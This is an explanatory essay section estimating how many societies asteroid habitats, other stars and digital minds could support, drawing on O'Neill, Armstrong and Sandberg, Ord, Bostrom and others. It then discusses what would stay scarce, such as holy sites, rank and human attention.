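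Builders could get round the nitrogen shortage by enclosing less air or by importing nitrogen. The torus has about 6,900 cubic metres of air for each person, most of it in the open space above the ground. With 1,000 cubic metres each, and the thinner, oxygen-rich air that *Space Settlements* considers for large habitats, a person would need about 0.2 tonnes of nitrogen. Nitrogen could also come from Saturn's moon Titan, whose atmosphere is nearly all nitrogen and has a mass of about 9 × 10^15 tonnes. Even with as much air per person as the torus, 2.4 quadrillion people would need 5.3 × 10^15 tonnes. The shortage would therefore probably limit the height of the ceilings rather than the number of towns. The estimate of the belt's composition is rough, because spacecraft have brought back samples from only a few asteroids and none from Ceres.

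### The figure of ten quadrillion

Writers on space often claim that the solar system could support 10 quadrillion (10^16) people. The planetary scientist John S. Lewis popularised the number in the 1990s in his work on asteroid mining. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (Shubov 2021) repeats it and allows each person 10,000 tonnes of structure, about 120 times as much as a cruise liner has per cabin.

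Multiplying the two gives 10^20 tonnes, about forty times the mass of the belt. The abstract of a companion paper, *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021), gives 10^19 tonnes for the same population, still four times the mass of the belt. Shubov also counts on Mercury, the Kuiper Belt, and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, and 10^20 tonnes is less than a third of the mass of Mercury alone. So at his standard of living, a population of 10^16 assumes that people are willing to consume a large part of a planet.

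The belt alone could support 10 quadrillion (10^16) people only if each used about 240 tonnes of material, roughly half of what Janhunen's compact design needs. O'Neill's largest habitats could come close to that figure. He estimated that one would take 1.4 billion cubic metres of material, or around 200 tonnes per person if it housed 20 million people, the most its farms could feed. He preferred a hundredth of that density. His limit for the asteroids was 20,000 times the population of 1974, or 78 trillion people, about a thirtieth of the central estimate here. Most of the gap between 78 trillion and 10 quadrillion comes from different assumptions about how much land people would want.

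Generating power would also add to the weight. In the companion paper's abstract, Shubov's civilisation generates 3 × 10^24 watts, or 300 megawatts per person. The lightest space power stations he lists are nuclear and weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt. At that rate, the power stations alone would weigh more than three times the 10^19 tonnes he gives for all structure and machinery. Thin solar collectors could be much lighter, but at 300 megawatts per person their weight would not be negligible.

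### Building a swarm

A Dyson swarm is a large number of collectors or habitats that orbit a star and together use much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with material from its planets. Many readers pictured a hollow ball, and Dyson replied that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible," as quoted in an undergraduate paper, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021). A rigid shell doesn't orbit, so only the strength of its material would hold it up against the star's gravity. The shell would also drift until it hit the star, and a large comet could break it. Separate objects in their own orbits avoid all three problems, and a few collisions would destroy only a few of them. However, a swarm dense enough to catch most of the light would have many crossing orbits,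 so it would need traffic control.

No workforce could build billions of habitats by hand, so every serious plan relies on machines that make machines. Shubov describes a factory with four parts: a power station, a plant that mines and refines local rock, a plant that shapes the metal and assembles machines, and a transport system. Most of its output would go into enlarging all four, and at first it would import its most complicated components. Operators on Earth would run a factory on the Moon remotely, while factories on Mercury or in the asteroid belt would have crews on site.

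Shubov expects the factory to reach 10^19 tonnes after about 50 doublings. Fifty doublings multiply the mass by about 10^15, so the first factory would weigh roughly 9,000 tonnes. At one doubling a year, the fastest pace consistent with the estimates for an automated economy on Earth, the growth would take 50 years. O'Neill allowed six years for one colony to build another, and at that pace it would take 300. Longer supply routes would also slow growth, since a shipment between planets can take months or years.

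People would take much longer to fill the living space than machines would take to build it. At 1 per cent growth a year, the present population would need nearly 1,300 years to reach 2.4 quadrillion. O'Neill estimated that at the 1970 growth rate of almost 2 per cent, people would use up the asteroids in about 500 years.

Shubov warns that a factory able to copy itself without human help may need the work of trillions of experts. Superintelligence might supply that expertise, but it would not supply experience of running such a factory, and Shubov expects unforeseen difficulties. His less ambitious version, with human operators and imported parts, is meant to be possible without solving the whole problem at once.

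Heat would make a swarm harder to build and to operate. Mercury is an obvious source of material because it is rich in metal and close to the Sun, where sunlight carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, more than six times as much as at the Earth's distance. But its surface swings between 449 °C by day and −170 °C at night, which would be hard on machinery, so Smith prefers to build on Mars. A complete swarm would also have to radiate away all the energy it absorbs. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, its outer surface would settle at about 120 °C. To keep it near 27 °C, builders would have to spread the swarm over a sphere about 1.7 times as wide. The towns in the central estimate use so little of the Sun's light that they would not affect one another's cooling.

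Taking apart a whole planet would be slow for the same reason. Lifting all of Mercury into space takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, as much as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. If the machinery also produced a tenth of that amount as waste heat, Mercury's surface would take about 1,300 years to radiate it away at about 730 °C. Radiators high above the surface would shorten that. Mining a few per cent of the planet would be much quicker.

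Cost stopped the 1970s plans for space colonies. O'Neill estimated that his first colony would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 money, slightly less than the Apollo programme. He assumed that shipping to L5 would cost $425 a pound, or about $5,600 a kilogram in 2018 money. According to Shubov, reaching low orbit cost about $18,500 a kilogram until around 2010, and $1,400 by 2018. Since L5 costs several times as much to reach as low orbit, the price is now fairly close to what O'Neill assumed. Smith's main cost objection is to Mercury, because a spacecraft has to change speed by 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit there, compared with 2.8 at Mars. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo was planned to take seven years and make nine close passes by planets before entering orbit around Mercury.

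These costs apply mainly to the first factory. Once machines on Mercury copy themselves from local rock, the main requirement is the energy to lift their products off the planet. Lifting one person's 1,000 tonnes takes about as much energy as that person would use in three years at 100 kilowatts. Lifting the same mass off an asteroid takes far less, because gravity there is very weak. Engineering estimates can't settle who would be entitled to the asteroids.

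### What people have tried

The habitat designs all assume that people can live for generations on recycled air, water and food. *View to the Future* predicted that colonists would "almost surely" work out the principles within the first few years. The best-known test was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona covering 1.27 hectares, where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent over sixteen months, until staff outside pumped more in. Microbes in the rich soil had been consuming the oxygen, and the concrete absorbed the carbon dioxide they gave off, so plants could not turn it back into oxygen. Most of the pollinating insects died out. The crew grew about four-fifths of their food, lost weight, and split into two factions that barely spoke.

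The farm fed roughly 30 people per hectare, while O'Neill had assumed 143, extrapolating from unusually good harvests in the Philippines. If energy and matter are plentiful, lower yields needn't reduce the number of towns much, because crops tolerate more radiation than people and don't need the heavy shield. The loss of oxygen is more instructive. Nobody had predicted it, though the chemistry was simple in hindsight, and a superintelligent designer would probably have foreseen the concrete's role.

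Smaller systems have come closer to balance. In the Soviet BIOS-3 experiments in Siberia, crews of up to three lived for as long as six months on air renewed by plants and algae, but brought in some of their food. Volunteers in Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing took turns living in a sealed base for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and its operators reported recycling about 98 per cent of the material. The International Space Station now recovers about 98 per cent of its water, but all of its food still comes from Earth. None of these tests ran for three years without outside help, and none included a child.

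Perfect recycling would be less important in a large habitat than on a small ship. The torus has about 2.2 tonnes of oxygen per person, enough for seven years of breathing without recycling, so its people would have time to notice a problem and fix it. The rock in their shield would also contain several hundred tonnes of oxygen per person, which machines with plenty of power could extract.

It is less certain how much gravity people need to stay healthy. Only the twelve astronauts who walked on the Moon have lived in partial gravity, and none stayed for more than about three days. Japanese researchers kept mice on the space station in a centrifuge that imitated the Moon's gravity. The mice kept most of their muscle, but the fibres changed type much as they do in weightlessness. NASA's study group assumed that anything from 0.7 to 1 times the Earth's gravity would be healthy, without evidence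 from people who had lived at the lower figure. Habitats can avoid the question by spinning fast enough for full gravity. Nobody has lived in a spinning habitat in space, but tests in the 1960s, in which volunteers lived in slowly turning rooms, suggest that most people tolerate one turn a minute and adapt to about three. O'Neill's smallest cylinder would turn 2.9 times a minute.

No mammal has yet gone from conception to birth in space. Soviet scientists flew male and female rats together in 1979, and none of the females gave birth. If children turn out to need something close to the Earth's gravity, Mars's gravity would be too weak, and the 117 billion people who might have lived on its surface would also have to live in spinning habitats, which could provide enough.

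## How many more would other stars and digital minds allow?

The asteroid belt could hold about 240 billion towns of 10,000 people, and the Sun is one of roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Settling other stars would multiply the number of towns, as would filling some towns with digital people, who would run on computers and need no soil, air or heavy shielding. Nobody has built the technology for either, and people disagree about whether a society of digital people would be a human society.

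### Sending machines to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how one solar system could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that the journey takes few enough resources to make the absence of visible aliens puzzling, and didn't expect anyone to follow their plan exactly. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything in nature, including things that reproduce, and to automate any task people can do.

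Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up rock, turn it into more solar collectors and throw them into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

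This is almost certainly too fast, because nine-tenths of the power goes into processing and losses. If all of that became heat on Mercury's surface, the planet would take more than 100,000 years to radiate it away at 730 °C, so most of the processing would have to happen in space. But the launches need so little energy that the plan doesn't depend on dismantling the whole planet.

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that the smallest acorns weigh a gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Magnetic launchers in space accelerate the probe, so it carries only the fuel it needs to stop. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket takes about 31 tonnes of fuel. Stopping it from 99 per cent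 of the speed of light would take a mass of fuel greater than Jupiter's, so the faster probes use nuclear fusion or antimatter.

| Launch speed | Brakes | Launch mass | Bright galaxies reached | Probes sent | Launch time, using all the Sun's light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 230 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 760 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
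| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The launch that takes six hours with all the Sun's light would take about 700 years if the swarm caught a millionth of it. The towns in the asteroid belt would use more than a millionth. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious 1980 design, the launch would take about 900 to 11,400 years even with all the Sun's light.

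Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. They calculate that R is about 31 for the farthest galaxies and send 40 to be safe. Because the dust is in the exponent, ten times as much of it would raise 31 to about 700 trillion. They concede that reaching anything beyond the nearest galaxies would then be problematic. Slower probes are much safer. At half the speed of light R is below 2, so even ten times the dust would require at most about 1,000 probes per galaxy, which the Sun could power in about ten days.

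The plan delivers only machines, so people would have to get there some other way. A journey between galaxies takes millions of years, far longer than any crewed ship in the starship studies would travel. The machines might carry human cells and raise children on arrival, an idea Hein (2016) mentions in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*. Digital people would be much easier to send. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond could in theory store the brain connections of everyone in Britain.

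### Why most galaxies are out of reach

The space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds our galaxy together with 54 others in what astronomers call the Local Group, but everything beyond the group is moving away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far anything that leaves now could ever get. He measures distances as they are today, so that a galaxy moving away only because space expands keeps a fixed distance on his scale. On that scale, a ray of light covers less ground each year, and the total distance it can ever cover is

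r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is how much larger space is at time t than it is today. When space has stretched a thousandfold, light covers only a thousandth of a light-year per year on this scale. In the standard model of cosmology, a(t) eventually doubles every 12 billion years, so the yearly distances shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total of 16.5 billion light-years. Nothing that leaves the Earth today can ever reach a galaxy farther away than that.

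People can see much farther than they could ever travel, to 46.4 billion light-years, because the light arriving now set out when everything was closer together. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies within that distance are still reachable. Those roughly 20 billion galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, and in about 150 billion years only the Local Group will still be reachable.

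The loss of three galaxies a year is only about one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the ships' speed, their chance of success or the quality of the societies they founded by even one part in five billion.

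Slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies. A ship that maintains a fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far as light, so it can reach f³ times the volume. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach a thousandth of the galaxies that light can. At half the speed of light, Ord's method gives about 2.5 billion galaxies, more than twenty times the 116 million in the table above. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure is lower because they count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast. Expansion slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so it covers about half the distance of one that stops along the way to speed up again.

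These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Since 2024 the DESI project, which maps millions of galaxies, has reported hints that dark energy is weakening. A mild weakening would leave a finite limit like Ord's, as long as the expansion kept accelerating. If the acceleration ever stopped for good, there would be no final limit, though the stars might burn out before ships reached them.

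### Towns around other stars

The table multiplies the 240 billion towns by the number of stars. The middle rows use Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, which work out to about 300 billion stars per bright galaxy.

| Region settled | Stars | Towns of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 2.5 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Galaxies reached by coasting, launched at 50% of light speed | 3 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^30 |
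| The same, launched at 80% | 2 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^31 |
| The same, launched at 99% | 1 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^32 |
| Ord's limit, at the speed of light | 10^21 to 10^23 | 2 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^34 |

These totals assume that every star has as much easily mined rock as the Sun's asteroid belt. Astronomers know little about asteroid belts around other stars, and the average star has only half the Sun's mass. But the totals also leave out planets and moons, which in our solar system contain about a million times as much matter as the belt, though most of it is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn.

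The towns also would not all exist at the same time. Even at the speed of light, ships would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent of them, while the Sun will burn out in about 5 billion years.

Societies this far apart could have little contact. A message to the nearest star and its reply would take more than eight years, and a reply from the far side of the Milky Way would take more than 100,000. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so an exchange would take 5 million years. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange a few hundred messages and replies before the expansion of the universe separated them for good. Once a ship had travelled more than 8.2 billion light-years, neither the ship nor any signal it sent from there could ever return.

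Distant galaxies therefore add to the number of societies without giving people more to choose from. Someone unhappy with her town could move to one of the thousands or millions nearby, but a better town in Andromeda would be no use to her. The extra societies matter mainly to people who care how many good lives or ways of life exist anywhere, and to groups that want to be left alone forever.

Other galaxies might not add many new ways of life. Armstrong and Sandberg note that if one civilisation launches directly at every galaxy, each colony is at most two steps of settlement from the original culture, which makes central control easier. Billions of galaxies could then hold copies of one plan. Ord, however, expects that it would be hard to keep distant settlements to their founders' goals, and that their values could drift until they were in effect new civilisations.

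### How much power would a digital mind need?

Sandberg (1999) argues in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that intelligent beings would have good reasons to live as software, since they would need fewer resources and could change themselves more easily. The number that could live around one star depends largely on how much energy their thinking takes.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. Before a computer erases one bit of memory, the bit could be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The lost uncertainty has to go somewhere, and it normally leaves as heat. The least energy needed is

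E = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts would therefore allow at most about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. If a human-like mind needs 10^17 erasures a second, the Sun could power about 10^30 minds. That is about 500 trillion times the number of people the asteroid belt could hold.

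The figure of 10^17 bit erasures a second is a guess. If each operation erases about a hundred bits, it matches Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to equal a brain. Hein uses 10^20 operations a second and cites a 2008 study of brain simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom. That study gives about 10^18 for a model that tracks when each neuron fires, and about 10^25 for one that follows the chemistry inside the cells. The table also assumes a hundred erasures per operation.

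| Estimate of what a mind needs | Operations per second | Least power per mind | Minds the Sun could power | Societies of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 0.3 milliwatts | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| Simulated firing of neurons | 10^18 | 0.3 watts | 10^27 | 10^23 |
| Hein | 10^20 | 29 watts | 10^25 | 10^21 |
| Simulated cell chemistry | 10^25 | 2.9 megawatts | 10^20 | 10^16 |

Landauer's limit is also a reason to doubt the higher estimates. A brain that runs on 12 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 4 × 10^21 bits a second. At a hundred erasures per operation, the last two rows exceed that, so they describe an inefficient way of imitating a brain. A machine organised more like a brain should need fewer erasures.

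On Binder's figures, current hardware uses 400 watts to perform 10^15 operations a second, over a million times the theoretical minimum. Powering and cooling computers also takes matter. Hein expects solar cells and radiators that each handle a kilowatt per kilogram. At that rate, using all the Sun's light would take more than twice the mass of Mercury, not counting the computers themselves. The asteroid belt alone would provide enough material to use about 0.3 per cent of the light.

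With today's chips, each mind would need roughly 5 kilograms of servers, solar cells and radiators. The asteroid belt could supply enough material for about 5 × 10^20 minds, some 200,000 times the number of people it could hold in habitats. Hein's probe would carry a single human-equivalent mind in the 2050s, weigh 260 tonnes and draw about 100 megawatts. If every mind needed that much mass and power, the belt would support only about four times as many digital minds as people, and each mind would use a thousand times as much power as a person in a habitat. Most of the advantage of digital people therefore comes from efficient hardware and a low estimate of what a mind needs.

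A town of 10,000 digital people on today's chips would need about 330 servers and 4 megawatts, if Carlsmith's estimate is right and someone could write the software. On Earth, the 1 per cent limit on waste heat would allow 3 trillion such minds, compared with 120 billion people. A digital society would not need a minimum population for genetic reasons, and it could preserve its skills by copying. Copying would also let a population use up any allotment of power very quickly.

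If the minds ran fast, distance would slow their communication even within one solar system. Light would take 28 minutes to cross a swarm that radiated all the Sun's energy at 300 kelvin. To minds running a thousand times faster than ours, that would feel like almost three weeks. Sandberg points out that fast computers have to be compact to avoid such delays, but compact ones are harder to cool.

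Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, and a computer can avoid erasing its intermediate results by keeping them, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to its starting state. Such reversible computing still has to erase bits to correct errors, but it could support far more minds on the same power. Colder computers would also need less energy per erasure. A swarm at 30 kelvin could support ten times as many minds as one at 300 kelvin on the same power, but it would need 10,000 times the surface to radiate the heat.

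### Lives over all time

The best-known counts of possible future lives come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around ours, contains 10^13 stars. With 10 billion people around each star, it would hold 10^23 people at a time. If computers powered by each star ran 10^42 operations a second and each mind needed 10^17, it would hold 10^38 digital people at a time. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^14 possible lives, or 10^29 if the lives are digital. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

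Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts lives over the whole future instead. He supposes that a tenth of the reachable stars, which number up to 10^20, have a habitable planet that supports a billion people for a billion years. If people live a century, that makes 10^35 lives. He suggests perhaps 10^43 if people live in O'Neill's cylinders, and at least 10^58 if they are digital.

Far fewer people would be alive at any one time. The 10^35 lives come from a population of 10^28, enough for 10^24 towns of 10,000. If stars shine for about 30 billion years, as Bostrom assumes, the 10^58 digital lives come from roughly 3 × 10^49 minds running at once. The number of societies over all time also depends on how long each one lasts. If a typical society lasted a thousand years, a million could follow one another in each place over a billion years.

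The total would still be finite. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that conscious life made of matter is unlikely to last forever in any kind of universe.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources, go dormant and wait. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its final temperature of roughly 10^−30 kelvin, and each joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used then, would power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

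The full gain is out of practical reach. At the lowest temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to cool down again. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^−8 kelvin more realistic, since quantum effects start to limit computers below that. The universe will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, when the gain over today would be a few hundred million times.

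Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that waiting gains nothing until much later, because the basic resource is order, not energy. A computer can put its waste heat into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be, such as a cold object next to a hot one, instead of releasing it into the sky. A heat engine running between the two objects can power erasures until their temperatures are equal, and one unit of order erases one bit whatever the temperature of the sky. So a civilisation could compute now without reducing what it can do later. It would gain from waiting only after it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up all the order in it.

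Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised his argument fairly, and their reply seems right about the physics. But it assumes that a civilisation can compute reversibly and control its waste heat. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that radiating waste heat into the sky while the sky is still warm gives up a later gain. A swarm of 10^30 minds radiating at 300 kelvin does this, and so does every space habitat. People who want societies to exist soon would accept the loss, because waiting increases only the total over all time and leaves fewer societies, or none, in the meantime.

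### Would a digital society be a human society?

Whether digital people count changes the estimates in this section more than anything except the number of galaxies. The asteroid belt supports 240 billion towns of biological people, while the Sun might power 10^26 towns of digital people.

The main dispute about digital minds is whether they could be conscious. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she sees red and feels pain. If the chips could not support consciousness, hers would have to fade or vanish without her noticing, which Chalmers finds very implausible.

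John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that running a program cannot give a computer a mind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands no Chinese, and Searle argues that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Functionalists reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and would still not understand. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch object on different grounds. In their theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. An ordinary computer would therefore have almost none, whatever program it ran, but a machine built more like a brain might be conscious.

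Other critics cited by Hein argue that human intelligence depends on having a body that senses the world and acts in it. Hein suggests giving a simulated brain a virtual environment or a robot body. Either would increase the resources each mind needs, though Bostrom expects that simulating a mind with a convincing environment would take little more computing than simulating the mind alone.

Identity is a separate problem for anyone hoping to move into a digital society. If a computer runs a copy of a woman's brain while she is still alive, there are two people with her memories, and they can't both be her. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity matters less than people think, as long as somebody continues one's memories and character. In a 2020 survey of philosophers run by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive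 having her brain replaced by a digital copy, while about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she would die. About 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious. The identity problem doesn't arise for digital people who aren't copies of anyone, so a digital society could exist even if nobody could move to one.

Copying would also widen the gap between the number of societies and the number of distinct ways of life. Somebody could duplicate a digital town overnight, so trillions of digital societies might differ very little from one another.

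Some ways of life also depend on bodies. A community that centres on farming, shared meals, childbirth or burial could simulate these, but its members might reasonably object that a simulated harvest doesn't feed anyone. Other people would be glad to leave illness and ageing behind. Digital people who never die could still meet the definition of a society if they kept creating new members, though with much less turnover between generations.

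A digital society would find it harder to govern itself, because whoever controls the servers can pause, copy or alter everyone on them. No government can do this to people with bodies. A digital town would therefore need to control its own hardware and power supply to count as a society in the sense used here.

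## What would stay scarce however much was built?

Machines could build billions of towns, but there would still be only one Jerusalem. Building more can't create a second original of anything or let two people come first. It also can't keep up forever with a population that keeps doubling, or satisfy a person whose wants have no limit. Some of these shortages would reduce the number of societies, while others would only affect how people live inside them.

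### One Jerusalem

The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is a walled platform of about 14 hectares. Jews revere it as the site of their two ancient temples, and Muslims as the place from which Muhammad rose to heaven. A Muslim trust backed by Jordan runs the compound, and Israel controls who enters. By custom Jews may visit but not pray there, though Israeli police now enforce that rule loosely. The site is holy to believers on both sides because of what they believe happened there, so few of them would want an exact copy, even though machines could build one in a space habitat.

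In the formula for N, the Temple Mount is a resource with an R of 1. A society that needs sole control of it has an F of 1, so the site can support only one such society. If every society had that need, N would be 1 however much rock and sunlight there was. Very few do, so the effect on the total is negligible, but the groups affected care intensely about the site. Sharing a site lowers F. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims use separate parts of the Cave of the Patriarchs, and each group has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. That arrangement followed a massacre of Muslim worshippers in 1994 and depends on Israeli soldiers.

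Believers sometimes accept a substitute for a holy site, though they may still want the original. Ethiopian tradition holds that King Lalibela built his rock-cut churches as a new Jerusalem for pilgrims who could not reach the old one. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main shrine on a neighbouring plot about every twenty years, and worshippers regard each new building as the same shrine. After the Romans destroyed the Second Temple in 70 CE, rabbis replaced sacrifice with prayer and study, but nearly two thousand years later traditional Jewish prayers still ask for the Temple's return.

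Unique places become scarcer per person as the population grows. Islam requires Muslims to make the pilgrimage to Mecca once in their lives if they are able. At about 2 million pilgrims a year, 160 million people can go during an eighty-year lifetime, or 8 per cent of the world's 2 billion Muslims. If there were a thousand times as many Muslims, only one in 12,500 could go at that rate. If the 2.4 quadrillion people whom the asteroid belt could support divided the Earth's land equally, each would get about 620 square centimetres, the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

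Some societies would insist on living on Earth, but its heat limit allows only about 12 million towns of 10,000 people. Those that insisted on a particular city would have far less room. Paris, at its present density, could hold about 200 such towns.

Unique things rarely take over an economy, because people find alternatives. The economist Philip Trammell gives examples in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because other firms kept inventing new drinks. Trammell values the *Mona Lisa* at around $900 million, less than the thriller *The Da Vinci Code* took in cinemas. These examples are reassuring about paintings and drinks but much less so about holy places, because a pilgrim would not accept a film as a substitute.

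### Rank

The economist Fred Hirsch called the best job or the best address positional goods, because their worth depends on others having less of them. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) he separated them from material goods such as food and washing machines, which growth can supply to everyone. His definition, quoted in Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or suffers from crowding. As people get richer, they spend more of their income competing for these goods, and much of the effort cancels out. If everybody takes another degree to get ahead, employers ask for more degrees. Fred Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

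Hirsch thought societies would reach these social limits before any physical ones, as Jackson recounts in *Social Limits to Growth*. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* adds that sharing the proceeds of growth more equally would not remove the social limits. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy.

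Hirsch's definition of positional goods covers both crowding and rank, but building more could relieve only the crowding. A quiet beach loses its appeal when too many people come, and machines could build more beaches, but they could not add another first place to a ranking.

Dividing people into more societies creates more first places. Today there is about one head of government for every 40 million people. Towns of 10,000 would have one mayor each, and societies of 150 would have one leader each. Separate rankings also create more first places. If a society of 150 ranked its members on fifty things, such as cooking, chess and singing, a different person could lead each ranking, and a third of the society would be best at something. In a society of a million, only one person in 20,000 would be. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, contrasts a world with many rankings with an episode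 of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everyone has a single score and competes to raise it.

These first places might satisfy people only if they didn't compare themselves with outsiders. Nozick imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150. His neighbours each sink only one, so everyone thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional player, arrives. In a world of many societies, a local champion could look up his rank among quadrillions of people.

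The evidence on whom people compare themselves with is mixed. The psychologist Herbert Marsh found that pupils of equal ability think less of themselves when their schoolmates are abler, and later studies found the same in dozens of countries. That suggests comparisons are mostly local. But *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes experiments in which people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group would not be allowed to have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and the excluded people were not their neighbours, which suggests that people also compare themselves with strangers. Separate societies would therefore probably reduce frustration over rank without ending it. A society that hid outside rankings from its members would also have to hide much of what they needed to know before deciding whether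 to leave.

Rank within a society doesn't affect how many societies there can be, but rank between societies could. Trammell calls armies, lawyers and marketing contest goods, because their value depends on how much one side has compared with the other. If everybody's armaments double, nobody is safer. If the largest force nearly always wins, each side has a reason to keep spending however much it already has. If every society put half its matter into defence, there would be half as many societies.

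### What would keep its price

Economists have recently asked what people would still pay for once machines could make nearly everything. Imas expects spending to move towards the relational sector, his name for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, worship and craft. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because food became cheap and people spent their growing incomes on other things. He expects a similar shift away from whatever AI makes cheap. In one of his experiments, bidders valued a human-made art print 44 per cent more when there was only one copy, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more, apparently because they assumed that a machine could always make another.

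Trammell doubts that human services will dominate spending, because people may keep inventing other things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, he suggests, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their money on singers. Singers still earn a negligible share of spending, because people invented cars and smartphones. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone who goes to a concert gives up whatever machines could offer for the same evening. When the two economists debated the question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, Imas stressed that it can't yet be settled because no one has systematically measured how much more people would pay to keep a human involved.

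Each person has a fixed amount of attention to give. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, starts from Herbert Simon's observation that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, and adds that when machines can write anything, it becomes hard to know whether a person stands behind the words. Machines could listen to everyone all day, but the average person can't receive more human attention than the average person gives, however many societies there are and whatever their size.

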